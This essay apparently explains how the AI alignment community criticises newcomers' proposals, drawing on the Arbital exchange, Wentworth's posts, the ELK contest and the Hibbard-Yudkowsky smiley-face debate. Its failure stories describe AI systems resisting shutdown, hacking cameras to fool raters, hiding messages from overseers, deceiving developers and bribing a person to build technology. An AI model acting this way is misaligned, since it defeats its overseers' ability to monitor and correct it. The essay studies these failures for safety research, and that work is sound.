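# How harsh criticism affects newcomers who propose AI alignment ideas

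## What newcomers propose and how the field answers

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. A small group of researchers and writers took up the subject in the 2000s, mostly online, and the large AI companies now employ teams to work on it. Much of the debate still happens on public forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can post. As a result, people with no record in the field regularly post plans for solving the whole problem, and others usually reply with a short explanation of why the plan fails.

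The problem comes from how developers make modern AI systems. They train a system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, the measure is how highly people rate the outputs. A system can score well because it learned what its developers wanted, or because it learned something else that happened to earn the same ratings. The difference may show only when the system meets situations unlike those in training, or does work that its overseers cannot check. Researchers disagree about how hard this is to fix. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands on a scale from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that runs from alignment being very easy to its being impossible. How people receive a simple plan depends a good deal on where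 they think alignment falls on that scale.

### The plans people bring

AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site maintained by the video-maker Rob Miles and his team, has a page called *Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?* for people who have just had such an idea. It lists eight plans, each in the form "Why can't we just...?" The plans are to tell the AI to be friendly, tell it to figure out what people want and do that, turn it off if it misbehaves, never give it a body, live in symbiosis with it, set a more powerful AI to control it, treat it like any other dangerous tool, or solve alignment through trial and error. The site describes these plans as generally agreed to be "flawed, incomplete, or hard to implement". These are different complaints, and an incomplete plan may still be worth working on.

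These plans are appealing because each can be stated in a sentence and borrows from something that already works. Machines have off switches, and engineers learn from bridges that collapse. Someone who has not heard the standard objections has no particular reason to expect AI to be an exception.

Prominent people propose such ideas too. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would not threaten humanity, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. The forum post *Raise It, Don't Cage It* expresses a related hope, that an AI's character will make it safe, rather than constraints on it. The person who posted it says at the top that the idea is their own and the text is a language model's unedited output. Writing up a plan now takes very little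 effort with a language model, but reading one carefully still takes as long as it did before.

### Why critics expect simple plans to fail

One proposal that meets a standard objection is to switch off an AI that misbehaves. *Why can't we just turn the AI off if it starts to misbehave?*, also on AISafety.info, answers that a capable AI might not want to be switched off and might succeed in preventing it. The AI wouldn't need to fear death. A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off, just as a parent who cared nothing for their own life would still want to stay alive to look after their child.

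The proposal to deny an AI a body gets a different reply, a failure story, which is a concrete account of how people could follow a proposal and still end badly. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first organisations to study alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines an AI with only internet access that orders custom proteins by email and persuades or bribes an unsuspecting person to mix them, as a first step towards technology of its own.

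*Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?* finds five faults that recur across proposals. Some plans only work while the human observers are smarter than the AI. Others rely on ordinary words that turn out to be too vague to use; "friendly" is an obvious candidate. Some solve one part of the problem but not the core, as when a stronger AI guards a weaker one and nothing guards the stronger. Some may work only in situations that resemble the training data. Others would take repeated tries to get right, when people are likely to get only one with a superintelligent system. This last fault is especially important because having only one try rules out the trial and error engineers normally use to make things safe. Other researchers answer that developers will have had many tries on weaker systems, where mistakes are survivable, before they build a superintelligent one.

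Another reason to distrust a plan before looking at it comes from cryptography. In *Schneier's Law* (2011), Bruce Schneier restated his long-standing rule that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can design a cipher that he himself cannot break. The designer's failure to find a flaw is therefore very weak evidence that the cipher is sound, so Schneier asks what else the designer has broken. A reader's comment under the post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, about a scheme he devised as a student in the 1970s and thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in code-breaking.

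Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* applies the rule from cryptography to alignment, advising people who want to demonstrate competence to expose flaws in existing solutions before they offer their own. (Arbital was a website for explanations of technical subjects, which Yudkowsky helped to start.) The analogy is good for designers, who miss flaws in their own work, but weaker for critics. A cryptographer who breaks a cipher can settle the argument by producing the secret message. An alignment critic usually describes how a system that nobody has built yet could fail, and the newcomer may reasonably ask how likely that failure is.

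### The "why not just" reply

Replies to these proposals have become a genre, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has written some of the best-known examples. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Wentworth argues that people who hand alignment research to an AI would be like that client. They would not know what to ask for, and they could not tell an expert answer from a confident wrong one, so under RLHF they would reward the wrong one about as readily. They also would not notice failures, so they could not fix them and try again. He concludes that people who hope to outsource the work should first acquire more expertise in it themselves, and he thinks that even partial expertise would help.

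A reviewer later wrote on the same page that the post is not charitable enough to its targets because it skips the main reason for hope, that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer adds that if this were false, a human who solved alignment could not convince anybody either. The reviewer does accept much of Wentworth's argument, including that a reckless company might consult its own AI about safety and then follow the reckless plan it got back. Together, the post and the review identify conditions the proposal would have to meet, which is more useful to a newcomer than a flat rejection.

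Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) takes a different, joking tone. It compares using one AI to oversee another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla, and it repeats in capital letters a punchline from a comic essay about computer hardware. The argument starts only after an imagined "clever researcher" protests at not being taken seriously. It is a serious argument that such plans are brittle, that something unforeseen always goes wrong, and that the error is unrecoverable because people were relying on the AI to notice errors.

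One commenter, who worked for a data-storage company, replied that engineers routinely build reliable storage out of unreliable parts. They also suggested an overseer AI whose only possible output is a signal to shut the other AI down, so that it could do little harm by failing. Wentworth answered that storage engineers can use information theory to work out how many errors their systems can survive, and that alignment has nothing comparable. He added that he mostly objected to plans in which one AI saving us from another is the primary mechanism of alignment. This objection is much narrower than the ridicule at the top of the post, and a newcomer who stopped reading before the comments would have seen only the broader criticism.

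Critics can deliver the same sort of verdict without mockery. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, went through about a dozen research directions and argued that most of them miss the hard part of the problem. He calls this part the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He presents most of his objections as imaginary dialogues. In one, a researcher proposes training AIs to be truthful so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares argues that this assumes a solution to the problem it was meant to solve, and asks how one would make the system truthful and keep it truthful after the turn. He says nobody knows how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue even a simple physical goal such as making diamonds, and truth is a much harder concept to define.

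Soares was answering established researchers, including Wentworth. He warned that the dialogues probably misrepresented people's views, admitted that he had not shown most of them to the people concerned, and called everyone he criticised "virtuous". He was no milder about newcomers, writing that most of them end up doing research that seems doomed to him because, even if it succeeded, it would have little bearing on the difficult parts. He described this as a subjective impression, "perhaps unfairly" put.

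### The same few ideas, and five years

The most specific claims about newcomers again come from Wentworth, who posts on LessWrong as johnswentworth, in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). He was responding to a suggestion that, because funders cannot pick out the best future researchers, they should act like venture capitalists and fund nearly everyone who wants to try. Wentworth replied that this only works if the bets differ, and that newcomers' bets are mostly similar.

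Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, such as using one AI to interpret another's internals or to find problems in another's plans. Those less familiar with the standard arguments tend to propose training on human feedback, or fixing problems until they go away. Those with a background in theory or older kinds of AI tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do. He noted that his own first idea was a variant of this. He estimated that most newcomers then need about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work, though he thought that practice in attacking their own plans could shorten this a great deal.

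Wentworth called these impressions "highly subjective and tentative", and he did not count anything. He drew them from people who happened to reach him, including about a dozen he had trained that summer at MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers. He also decided which ideas were bad and which work was useful, so a reader who disagrees with him about which research is promising will arrive at a different number of years for the same careers.

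Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He commented under the post that the ideas about using AI to help with alignment were "not crazy or bad ideas at all". He agreed that nobody yet knew how to make them work, but said he would tell a newcomer that they were whole research topics and not yet solutions. Another commenter recognised his own early ideas in that description. The field has since moved some way towards Hubinger's view. Training on human feedback became a standard method, and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is a long and serious treatment of the idea that Wentworth heard most often.

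The label can affect funding. The commenter Davidmanheim wrote that promising people who were willing to learn could already get funding for a few months of study, but that somebody interested only in one of the listed ideas would need "a really great argument" to get it.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Arbital, 2016

The argument about tone is older than any of these posts. Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page Yudkowsky created, addresses people who think they have one idea that solves everything, whether a simple design, a single guideline for all to follow or a large diagram full of boxes. It says there is a strong presumption against any such idea. It advises them to look over the known difficulties and the flaws in earlier proposals, then work on one subproblem or find a hole in somebody else's solution. It also says a good first contribution should be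 stated crisply enough that, if it is wrong, someone can show this today rather than in twenty years. The page remarks that aligning a machine intelligence must be very hard, "since so many people solve it in the first 15 seconds", and adds that researchers have already sat through a dozen terrible total solutions and are tired of them.

In June 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped develop RLHF, objected in the comments. He agreed that newcomers were likely to reinvent existing work, but he thought that the page, and MIRI's communication more broadly, ran a serious risk of seeming condescending. He thought the tone might be acceptable for a random person on LessWrong but was wrong for a machine learning researcher new to the subject, even one whose ideas were mistaken. Some of the phrasing, he wrote, would grate on people with far more academic credibility than almost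 anyone then working on the problem. He added that such researchers knew much more than MIRI about how to do good research, and that each side was ignoring the other because the other ignored it.

Christiano's second objection was that the advice to "pick a subproblem" assumes the field has divided the problem up correctly, which he found very unclear. Several approaches he thought plausible would look to MIRI like attempts to solve everything at once. In a comparison he admitted was unfair, he imagined a community that thinks of AI safety as a list of things a robot might do, such as hurting someone or stealing. A visitor from MIRI tells them that they need a better theory of logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out) and lays out a long agenda. They reply that the visitor should start with a subproblem, like preventing robots from physically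 injuring people.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He wrote that the page was "problematic in present form" and that a colleague should probably rewrite it, because too much of it was aimed at rescuing people who think they have solved everything in 15 seconds, some of them unfortunately prestigious. He thought the worry had a lot of merit but did not know what to do about it beyond the few edits he had made. He asked Christiano how he would handle such people, especially those of high status, or whether the field should just accept that it would always have them. Yudkowsky did not count Christiano among them. He suspected that Christiano's approach claimed too much for a simple idea, but Christiano had stated it clearly enough for others to criticise and was defending it in detail, and Yudkowsky had no objection to that.

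Christiano asked Yudkowsky which proposal a newcomer should attack when following the advice to poke holes. He thought MIRI's published results were only loosely related to safety. Yudkowsky suggested utility indifference, a scheme for adjusting an AI's goals so that it neither resists being switched off nor tries to be. The exchange on the page ends there, and the question about high-status solvers is unanswered. The Arbital page still has the joke about 15 seconds, but no longer has a phrase about respect in the field that Christiano had singled out.

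### What "harsh" runs together

Christiano was not asking Yudkowsky to tell newcomers that their plans work. People who complain of harsh treatment and people who defend it often mean different things by "harsh", and at least five of those meanings are worth distinguishing.

The verdict is the claim that the plan fails, and its truth doesn't depend on how politely the critic states it. Speed concerns how soon the verdict comes and how much of the plan the critic has taken in by then. The Arbital page is the extreme case, since Yudkowsky was judging plans he had not seen. Bluntness concerns wording. Here, "blunt feedback" means a negative verdict stated plainly, without softening or contempt. "Harsh critique" means negative feedback that is also dismissive, contemptuous or aimed at the person's competence. Soares's essay is mostly blunt in this sense. *Godzilla Strategies* is harder to classify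 because it mocks a type of plan, but a researcher who had just proposed such a plan could understandably take it personally.

The last of the five is silence, or on forums with voting, a few downvotes and no comment. This takes the reader almost no effort, but it gives the newcomer a verdict without a reason. Arbital's page partly defends it on the grounds that people are busy and, in any field, seldom engage with someone who shows no awareness of the usual obstacles. Miles's team has tried to reduce how much newcomers need to know before others will engage with them. *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [July 2023]* (2023) belongs to a monthly series of threads where people may ask uninformed questions without first searching for the answer.

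The speed, tone and definiteness of criticism vary separately. A critic can be kind or contemptuous whether they respond quickly or slowly, and a mentor who decides to be gentler still has to decide whether to be less definite. Evidence that insults drive people away would do little to show that plain refusals have the same effect.

One fear behind the disagreement is that soft replies waste years of newcomers' time. If Wentworth is even roughly right about the five years, a newcomer whom everybody encourages may spend a large part of a career on a plan that others could have refuted in an afternoon. Soares also sees harm to the field as a whole, which he expects to fail because too few people work on the central difficulty.

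Commenters on Wentworth's 2022 post repeatedly raised the other fear, that harsh replies teach people to stop having ideas. One reader worried that researchers drop ideas because success isn't guaranteed, even though failure isn't either, and so accumulate half-developed proposals. Wentworth answered that a plan that breaks at the first surprise will fail in practice, and that newcomers often argue about how likely one failure scenario is without asking what other failures it represents. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thought the community dismissed ideas too quickly, often for wrong reasons. Wentworth replied that proof is unavailable in such a young field, and that most people should not pursue ideas that look unlikely to work.

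Radford Neal commented that repeated dismissals might teach newcomers to accept them too readily. Suppose a newcomer offers one idea after another and a more experienced person explains why each one fails. The explanation for the second idea may itself be mistaken, and the field may need somebody who notices. Neal thought that a newcomer used to accepting dismissals was unlikely to be that person, and would find it easier to question an objection in a paper than one from a mentor in person. Wentworth said, in effect, that he shared the concern and gave his own trainees very little feedback on their ideas so that they would not learn to defer to him. Neither had figures for how many newcomers had given up a plan that deserved more work, or had kept at a hopeless one because nobody told them.

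## Checking whether a standard objection defeats the proposal

A mentor who answers a newcomer with a standard objection has usually given the same answer many times. The objection can be right about most plans of that kind and still miss the one under discussion, because the newcomer has changed the plan or because the objection only ever applied to one version of it. A critic can find out by going through six steps:

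1. Restate the proposal until its author agrees with the restatement.
2. Say which part of the alignment problem the proposal addresses.
3. Tell a failure story, in enough detail that somebody could find a mistake in it.
4. Name the class of failures that the story belongs to.
5. Let the author repair the proposal, then go back to step 3.
6. Give a verdict and say how confident it is.

### Builders and breakers

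Christiano, who complained about Arbital's tone in 2016, does much of his own research by repeating steps 3 to 5, an approach called the builder-breaker method. He thinks of a training method that might produce an aligned AI, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction, or one too weak or costly to compete with less careful rivals. When he finds one, he repairs the training method or thinks of another. One person can be both builder and breaker, as Christiano is, or two people can split the roles. Some mentors set this as an exercise.

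One of Christiano's examples is close to RLHF. An AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each plan it might carry out, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans whose videos people would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, so it finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't see and uses it to hack the cameras. The fake scene can look better than anything real, so the AI picks that plan. Christiano thinks something like this is likely eventually but far from certain. That is enough for him to drop the approach and look for another, because he wants a method for which nobody can tell such a story. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding one.

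A critic's objection can also be wrong. Christiano tested a later proposal by imagining an AI that modelled the world atom by atom, in terms no person could follow. This scenario contradicted itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer. He then found that a less extreme version, in which the AI's model is alien to people, did not have this flaw, so he went back to repairing the proposal. Nobody can check an objection this way if the critic states it in only one line.

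Christiano's standard is also much stricter than the one most newcomers have in mind. He rejects a method if it fails in a single plausible case, but one such case doesn't show that the method would probably fail in practice. A critic who says "This plan fails" could mean that it fails in one plausible case or that it would probably fail in practice, and the newcomer will usually assume the second.

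### The ELK contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, invited the public to play builder. The problem was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI to report what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. Developers train a second system, the reporter, to read the first one's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can only train it on questions whose answers people already know. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those questions. One reports what the AI knows, and the other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ when a thief fools the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains in plain language that such training gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth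 over what its questioner believes.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposal that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if a new counterexample could defeat it. This standard is also useful for mentors and moderators. If a newcomer's plan withstands the standard objections and fails only because the critic invented a new one, the newcomer has still contributed something.

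*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the judges considered 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, about one for every six proposals, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

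ARC published the results as a list of strategies, each with the counterexample that defeats it. The list covered about 90% of the submissions. One group of entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, since a reporter that only imitates a person watching the camera will answer the same way whether or not a thief has faked the picture. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the internal state only to pick at random among the possible worlds that fit the picture. This counterexample was already on ARC's list, so the best of these entries received only honourable mentions.

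Another group of entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that true information is useful. ARC replied that the reporter could hide messages to the second AI in its choice of words. Some entrants had anticipated this and stripped out the wording, or required the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then had to assume that the reporter would hide its messages in facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A builder can rule out that example by banning irrelevant questions, but ARC pointed out that many relevant facts are just as uncheckable whenever someone may have tampered with a camera, so the ban doesn't solve the general problem. ARC gave these entries prizes because defeating them took a further pessimistic assumption about the world.

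The judges said they had made many fuzzy judgement calls, had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made mistakes they lacked the time to correct. They also warned that not winning a prize was not a consistent sign that a proposal lacked value.

One entrant thought ARC had answered their proposal with a counterexample that didn't apply. A judge replied that ARC had filed the proposal under a different heading, about helping a second AI. The entrant answered that hidden messages weren't a problem for the proposal either, because the design rewarded accurate modelling and didn't reward the reporter for passing extra information. The judge then admitted misremembering the proposal, set out their reading of it step by step, showed how a system built that way would fail, and asked for pseudocode in case the reading was wrong. The entrant sent back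 a more exact version, which differed from the judge's. Both were experienced enough to discuss the mathematics, yet they needed several messages to establish what the proposal was. Critics who skip step 1 with a less technical newcomer probably misread the plan more often than they realise.

A commenter on the results objected to the standard itself, arguing that training data never fully determines what a system learns, so any solution has to assume something about the system's structure. Requiring the method to work for every possible system, the commenter said, therefore rules out the most promising approaches. Mark Xu of ARC had explained in the same thread that ARC would not relax the problem until it found a basic reason why the original was impossible. He said that after about nine months ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick, and he put the chance of a complete worst-case solution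 at perhaps one in three. His explanation is a good model for step 6 because a builder can learn from it what ARC has excluded and how likely Xu thinks a complete solution is.

### Robustness and guarantees

The debate under johnswentworth's 2022 post also concerns the difference between "could fail" and "will fail." Wentworth argues for rejecting plans that break at the first surprise because, he claims, a new domain always contains surprises nobody has thought of. He considers this perhaps the most certain thing anyone can say about advanced AI.

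Few people would dispute this, but it is hard to show that a particular newcomer's plan is that fragile. A failure story shows that the plan fails in one situation, and Wentworth agrees that the important question is how broadly the example generalises. A critic who tells the story without naming the class of situations it represents hasn't justified a confident rejection, and a newcomer who replies that the story is unlikely has answered everything the critic said.

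Wentworth also thought that people say "we just don't know" too readily. He argued that there is often plenty of evidence about close analogues of a plan, but it is harder to lay out than the result of a formal experiment, and people mistake that difficulty for uncertainty. Pope disagreed about how much such evidence can show. He thought it was very hard to reason correctly even with many experiments, and nearly impossible with none. His example was an AI that developers reward for making them smile. He called this a terrible idea that would probably fail, but said nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why it had to fail.

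Wentworth's last reply, that most people should drop ideas that look unlikely to work, changed the question from whether a plan fails to whether it is worth their time. He allowed for one or two people pursuing such an idea so that the field does not place all its bets on the same approaches. This is fair advice on how a busy researcher should spend their time, but it does not strengthen the objection, and it depends on the judgement of what looks unlikely, which Pope distrusts. A critic in this position can say "I think this is unlikely to work and I'm not going to look further", which is honest and leaves the newcomer free to find someone who will.

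The post gave few reasons for calling the ideas bad. When Chris Leong asked for reasons, another commenter pointed to Wentworth's "why not just" series, but described it as somewhat rough.

Hubinger answers step 2 by replying that using AI to help align AI is a set of research topics rather than a solution. If he is right, the objection that these ideas don't solve alignment is true but has little bearing on whether to work on them. He offered to help Wentworth make the best case for them. Nicholas Kross, a commenter, reported that somebody at a conference had imitated Wentworth's likely objections to Kross's ideas. Kross said he came to see the ideas as research topics and went off to study the main problems in more depth. "That's a research topic" can also be a polite way to avoid giving a verdict, because a topic can't fail. It becomes useful when the critic also names the open problem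 the newcomer would have to solve first.

### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a proposal in 2001 and argued about it with Yudkowsky for years. Hibbard was hardly a beginner, and he later wrote a book on the subject, but newcomers still face the same objection he did. Much of the correspondence survives.

Hibbard proposed that fairly simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the more intelligent machines were doing. Those machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values. In terms of step 2, this plan specifies what an AI should want and relies on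 training to make the AI want it.

By May 2003, Yudkowsky had described how an AI with these values could fail, in an email that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply. The AI could satisfy its values with a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins, and it would appear to work well until it had the power to replace people. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky changed the mannequins to microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy. The chapter also told the story of a US Army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days.

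In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) made three complaints. He said he had never proposed the Army's kind of network. He argued that any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would recognise faces better than people do, so a smiley would not fool it. He also said Yudkowsky was attacking an old version of the proposal. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that kept learning what counts as a happy human, with agreement from humans as its reinforcement. In a public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) put the second complaint more sharply, accusing Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason by assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

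Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the problem affects supervised learning and reinforcement in general. He wrote that anyone can respond to a failure story by saying a better algorithm wouldn't have the problem, but that Hibbard had not described such an algorithm. He also argued that later correction might not help, because a weak AI can't make microscopic smileys, so nobody gets the chance to mark one as wrong. By the time the AI can make them, a few people's frowns would count for little against a galaxy full of smileys.

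A week later Yudkowsky answered the charge of stupidity by distinguishing between telling two things apart and classifying them as people would like. Suppose the training data consists of three human smiles, labelled positive, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. The AI later encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smileys. One rule counts only the human smiles as positive, and another counts the smileys too. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and nothing in the new data shows which one the developers wanted. An AI can see every difference between a smiley and a face and still count both as positive, and more computing power would not change that. This answers Hibbard's point about contradictory assumptions.

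Yudkowsky thought the 2004 version was not different in any way that mattered, and he rewrote the story to fit it, replacing the smiles with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on classifications and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn what they agree on. People agree, for example, that a smiley is not a human. But a reward for agreement might teach an AI to want agreement itself, which is what Hibbard assumed, or Yudkowsky might be right that it would teach the AI to want the signs of agreement, which the speakers supply.

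Meanwhile, Hibbard had proposed a stronger version with six conditions. For example, the AI would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected that such an AI could simply find everyone's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that he meant long-term life satisfaction, which nobody sees in a person whose pleasure centres are permanently on, and that the AI would understand this too. Powell replied that no patch would be enough, because the AI would care about what makes people happy and not about what they say they want. This failure is different from the smileys, and a critic needs to consider them separately because answering one objection doesn't answer the other.

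Seventeen years after the exchange, Quintin Pope revisited the smiley-face objection in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He doubted that Hibbard's plan would work, but he denied that the objection unambiguously breaks it. In his view, reward reshapes how realistic agents think, and they do not simply try to maximise whatever rewarded them. The result depends on which rewards a system receives, what it was thinking before each one, and which habits of thought happened to accompany them. Alex Turner argues for the same general claim in *Reward is not the optimization target*, though he later added a note limiting the post to methods in which reward directly adjusts the system's behaviour, without a separate model for planning ahead. The limit affects Hibbard's case because his 2001 proposal also has the machines predict future happiness and value what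 they predict.

So the verdict depends on the version:

| Version | Effect of the smiley-face objection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, if the AI searches for whichever plan a fixed recogniser would score highest | Defeats it, because the search reaches situations where the score and happiness come apart | High, for a very powerful AI |
| 2001, if the recogniser only supplies rewards during training | Gives a plausible failure, but Pope disputes that the AI would come to want smiles | Moderate at most |
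| 2004, with a recogniser that keeps learning from human agreement | Needs a new story, such as the chirping speakers | Moderate at most |
| 2006, with the six conditions | Does not apply if the conditions hold, but nobody has said how to make an AI classify as humans do | High that the plan is incomplete |

Hibbard abandoned the fixed recogniser and told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. Yudkowsky still wanted to quote that version, because the later papers had no passage that would make as much sense to an outside reader, but he offered to add a footnote saying that Hibbard's ideas had changed. He quoted it again in *Magical Categories* (2008), after Hibbard had abandoned it, on the grounds that it came from a peer-reviewed journal and so was not a straw man.

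### Signs of a bad objection

The easiest bad objection to recognise is one that would defeat every proposal. "In some situation you haven't foreseen, the AI will do something terrible" is true of any plan, including the critic's own. Christiano treats such a sentence as the beginning of a failure story. He asks what the system learned, why it behaved well in training and what makes it turn harmful later. Sometimes the details contradict one another. Newcomers have an equally empty defence, that a better implementation would avoid the problem. Yudkowsky was right to reject it when Hibbard offered no such implementation.

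A critic should also be suspicious of an objection that stays the same after the newcomer repairs the plan. The repair may have missed the class of failure, in which case the critic can show the same flaw in the new version, as Yudkowsky did with the speakers. If it didn't miss it, the critic is still objecting to the old version.

Other objections rest on a disputed belief that the critic presents as settled. Pope points out that showing a plan would fail if certain beliefs about AI were true doesn't show that they are true. Even an experiment may not settle the dispute. Wentworth had described "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that might take over a training process, and another researcher built a small example in which one appeared. Pope thought the example was very unlike normal training. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini made it somewhat more realistic by raising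 the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000. The results were very different and weakly suggested that demons are rarer with more dimensions. People also disagreed about what those results meant.

Overconfidence is harder to spot in a single reply. In an argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by competing with a second network, had not worked on the first try. Pope notes that, according to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they had worked on the first try, with less than a day's work. One wrong guess about image generators is weak evidence about anyone's judgement of alignment plans. The error could be caught only because Yudkowsky had made a specific claim.

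A critic can think a plan is hopeless and still object to it specifically. *Reward button alignment* (2025) discusses a plan to make an AI work for people because it wants them to press its reward button. The post calls the plan terrible but, because people will be tempted to try it, examines how far it could go before it fails and what exactly would go wrong. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) describes another reinforcement-learning plan, then argues that it would produce an AI indifferent to whether people live or die, and that no easy patch would fix this. A newcomer who disagrees with either post can see which step to dispute.

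## Dismissed proposals that later became standard methods

In September 2022, Wentworth counted training an AI on human feedback among the bad ideas that newcomers start with. Less than three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly on human feedback, and the method is still in use. People who think the field rejects newcomers' ideas too quickly can cite several such cases to argue that confident dismissals are often wrong.

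Whether these dismissals were mistaken depends on what the critics predicted. Four of the ideas below come from Wentworth's list: training on human feedback, iterating until the problems go away, using AI to help align AI, and working out people's values from their behaviour. The fifth, telling the AI in plain language to be good, is the first plan on AISafety.info's list of easy solutions.

### Training on human feedback

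In RLHF, a model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts such choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to score a language model's answers from people's choices between pairs of answers, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person will prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

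Hibbard's 2001 plan had a similar outline, with a recogniser of human happiness in place of the reward model. Yudkowsky rejected much more than that plan, writing in *Magical Categories* that solving the problem means going "outside the paradigm of induction on human-labeled training data". He reasoned that a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled image only halves the number of sorting rules that still fit, so how the system sorts a new image depends almost entirely on the assumptions built into its learning method, which may not be the ones its developers would want. He also called most of those who wanted to build a friendly AI "utterly unsuited to the task".

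The count is correct, but developers have since found a better source of assumptions. They first train a language model to predict huge amounts of human text, then train it on ratings. The model therefore already groups things roughly as people do before it gets its first rating.

Hibbard eventually gave up his plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He connected this to work by Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and called the smiley-face argument moot. The error he admitted is close to objections he had met years earlier, including Powell's about pleasure centres and the euphoria drug in the email that Hibbard (2003) quoted in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. The critics were right that the plan would fail, but much of the dispute was about the smiley-face argument,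 which Hibbard never accepted. The correspondence doesn't show whether a politer exchange would have changed his mind sooner.

Christiano seems to have come up with the idea of using human feedback independently. He first wrote about it in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He expected simple versions to have problems and perhaps not work at all, because people are bad at judging the consequences of an AI's actions and an AI might behave well only until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop. He wanted to build the simple version so researchers could study these problems and work on fixes.

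Most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many in alignment, had a more ordinary objection, which was that human judgements were too expensive to train on. They were confident about this, but it proved wrong. In the first project, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. A team at OpenAI finished its first version for language models in 2019, and by early 2022 the company was using the method in its products. Wentworth's list came out several months later, so he wasn't predicting that nobody would find a use for the method.

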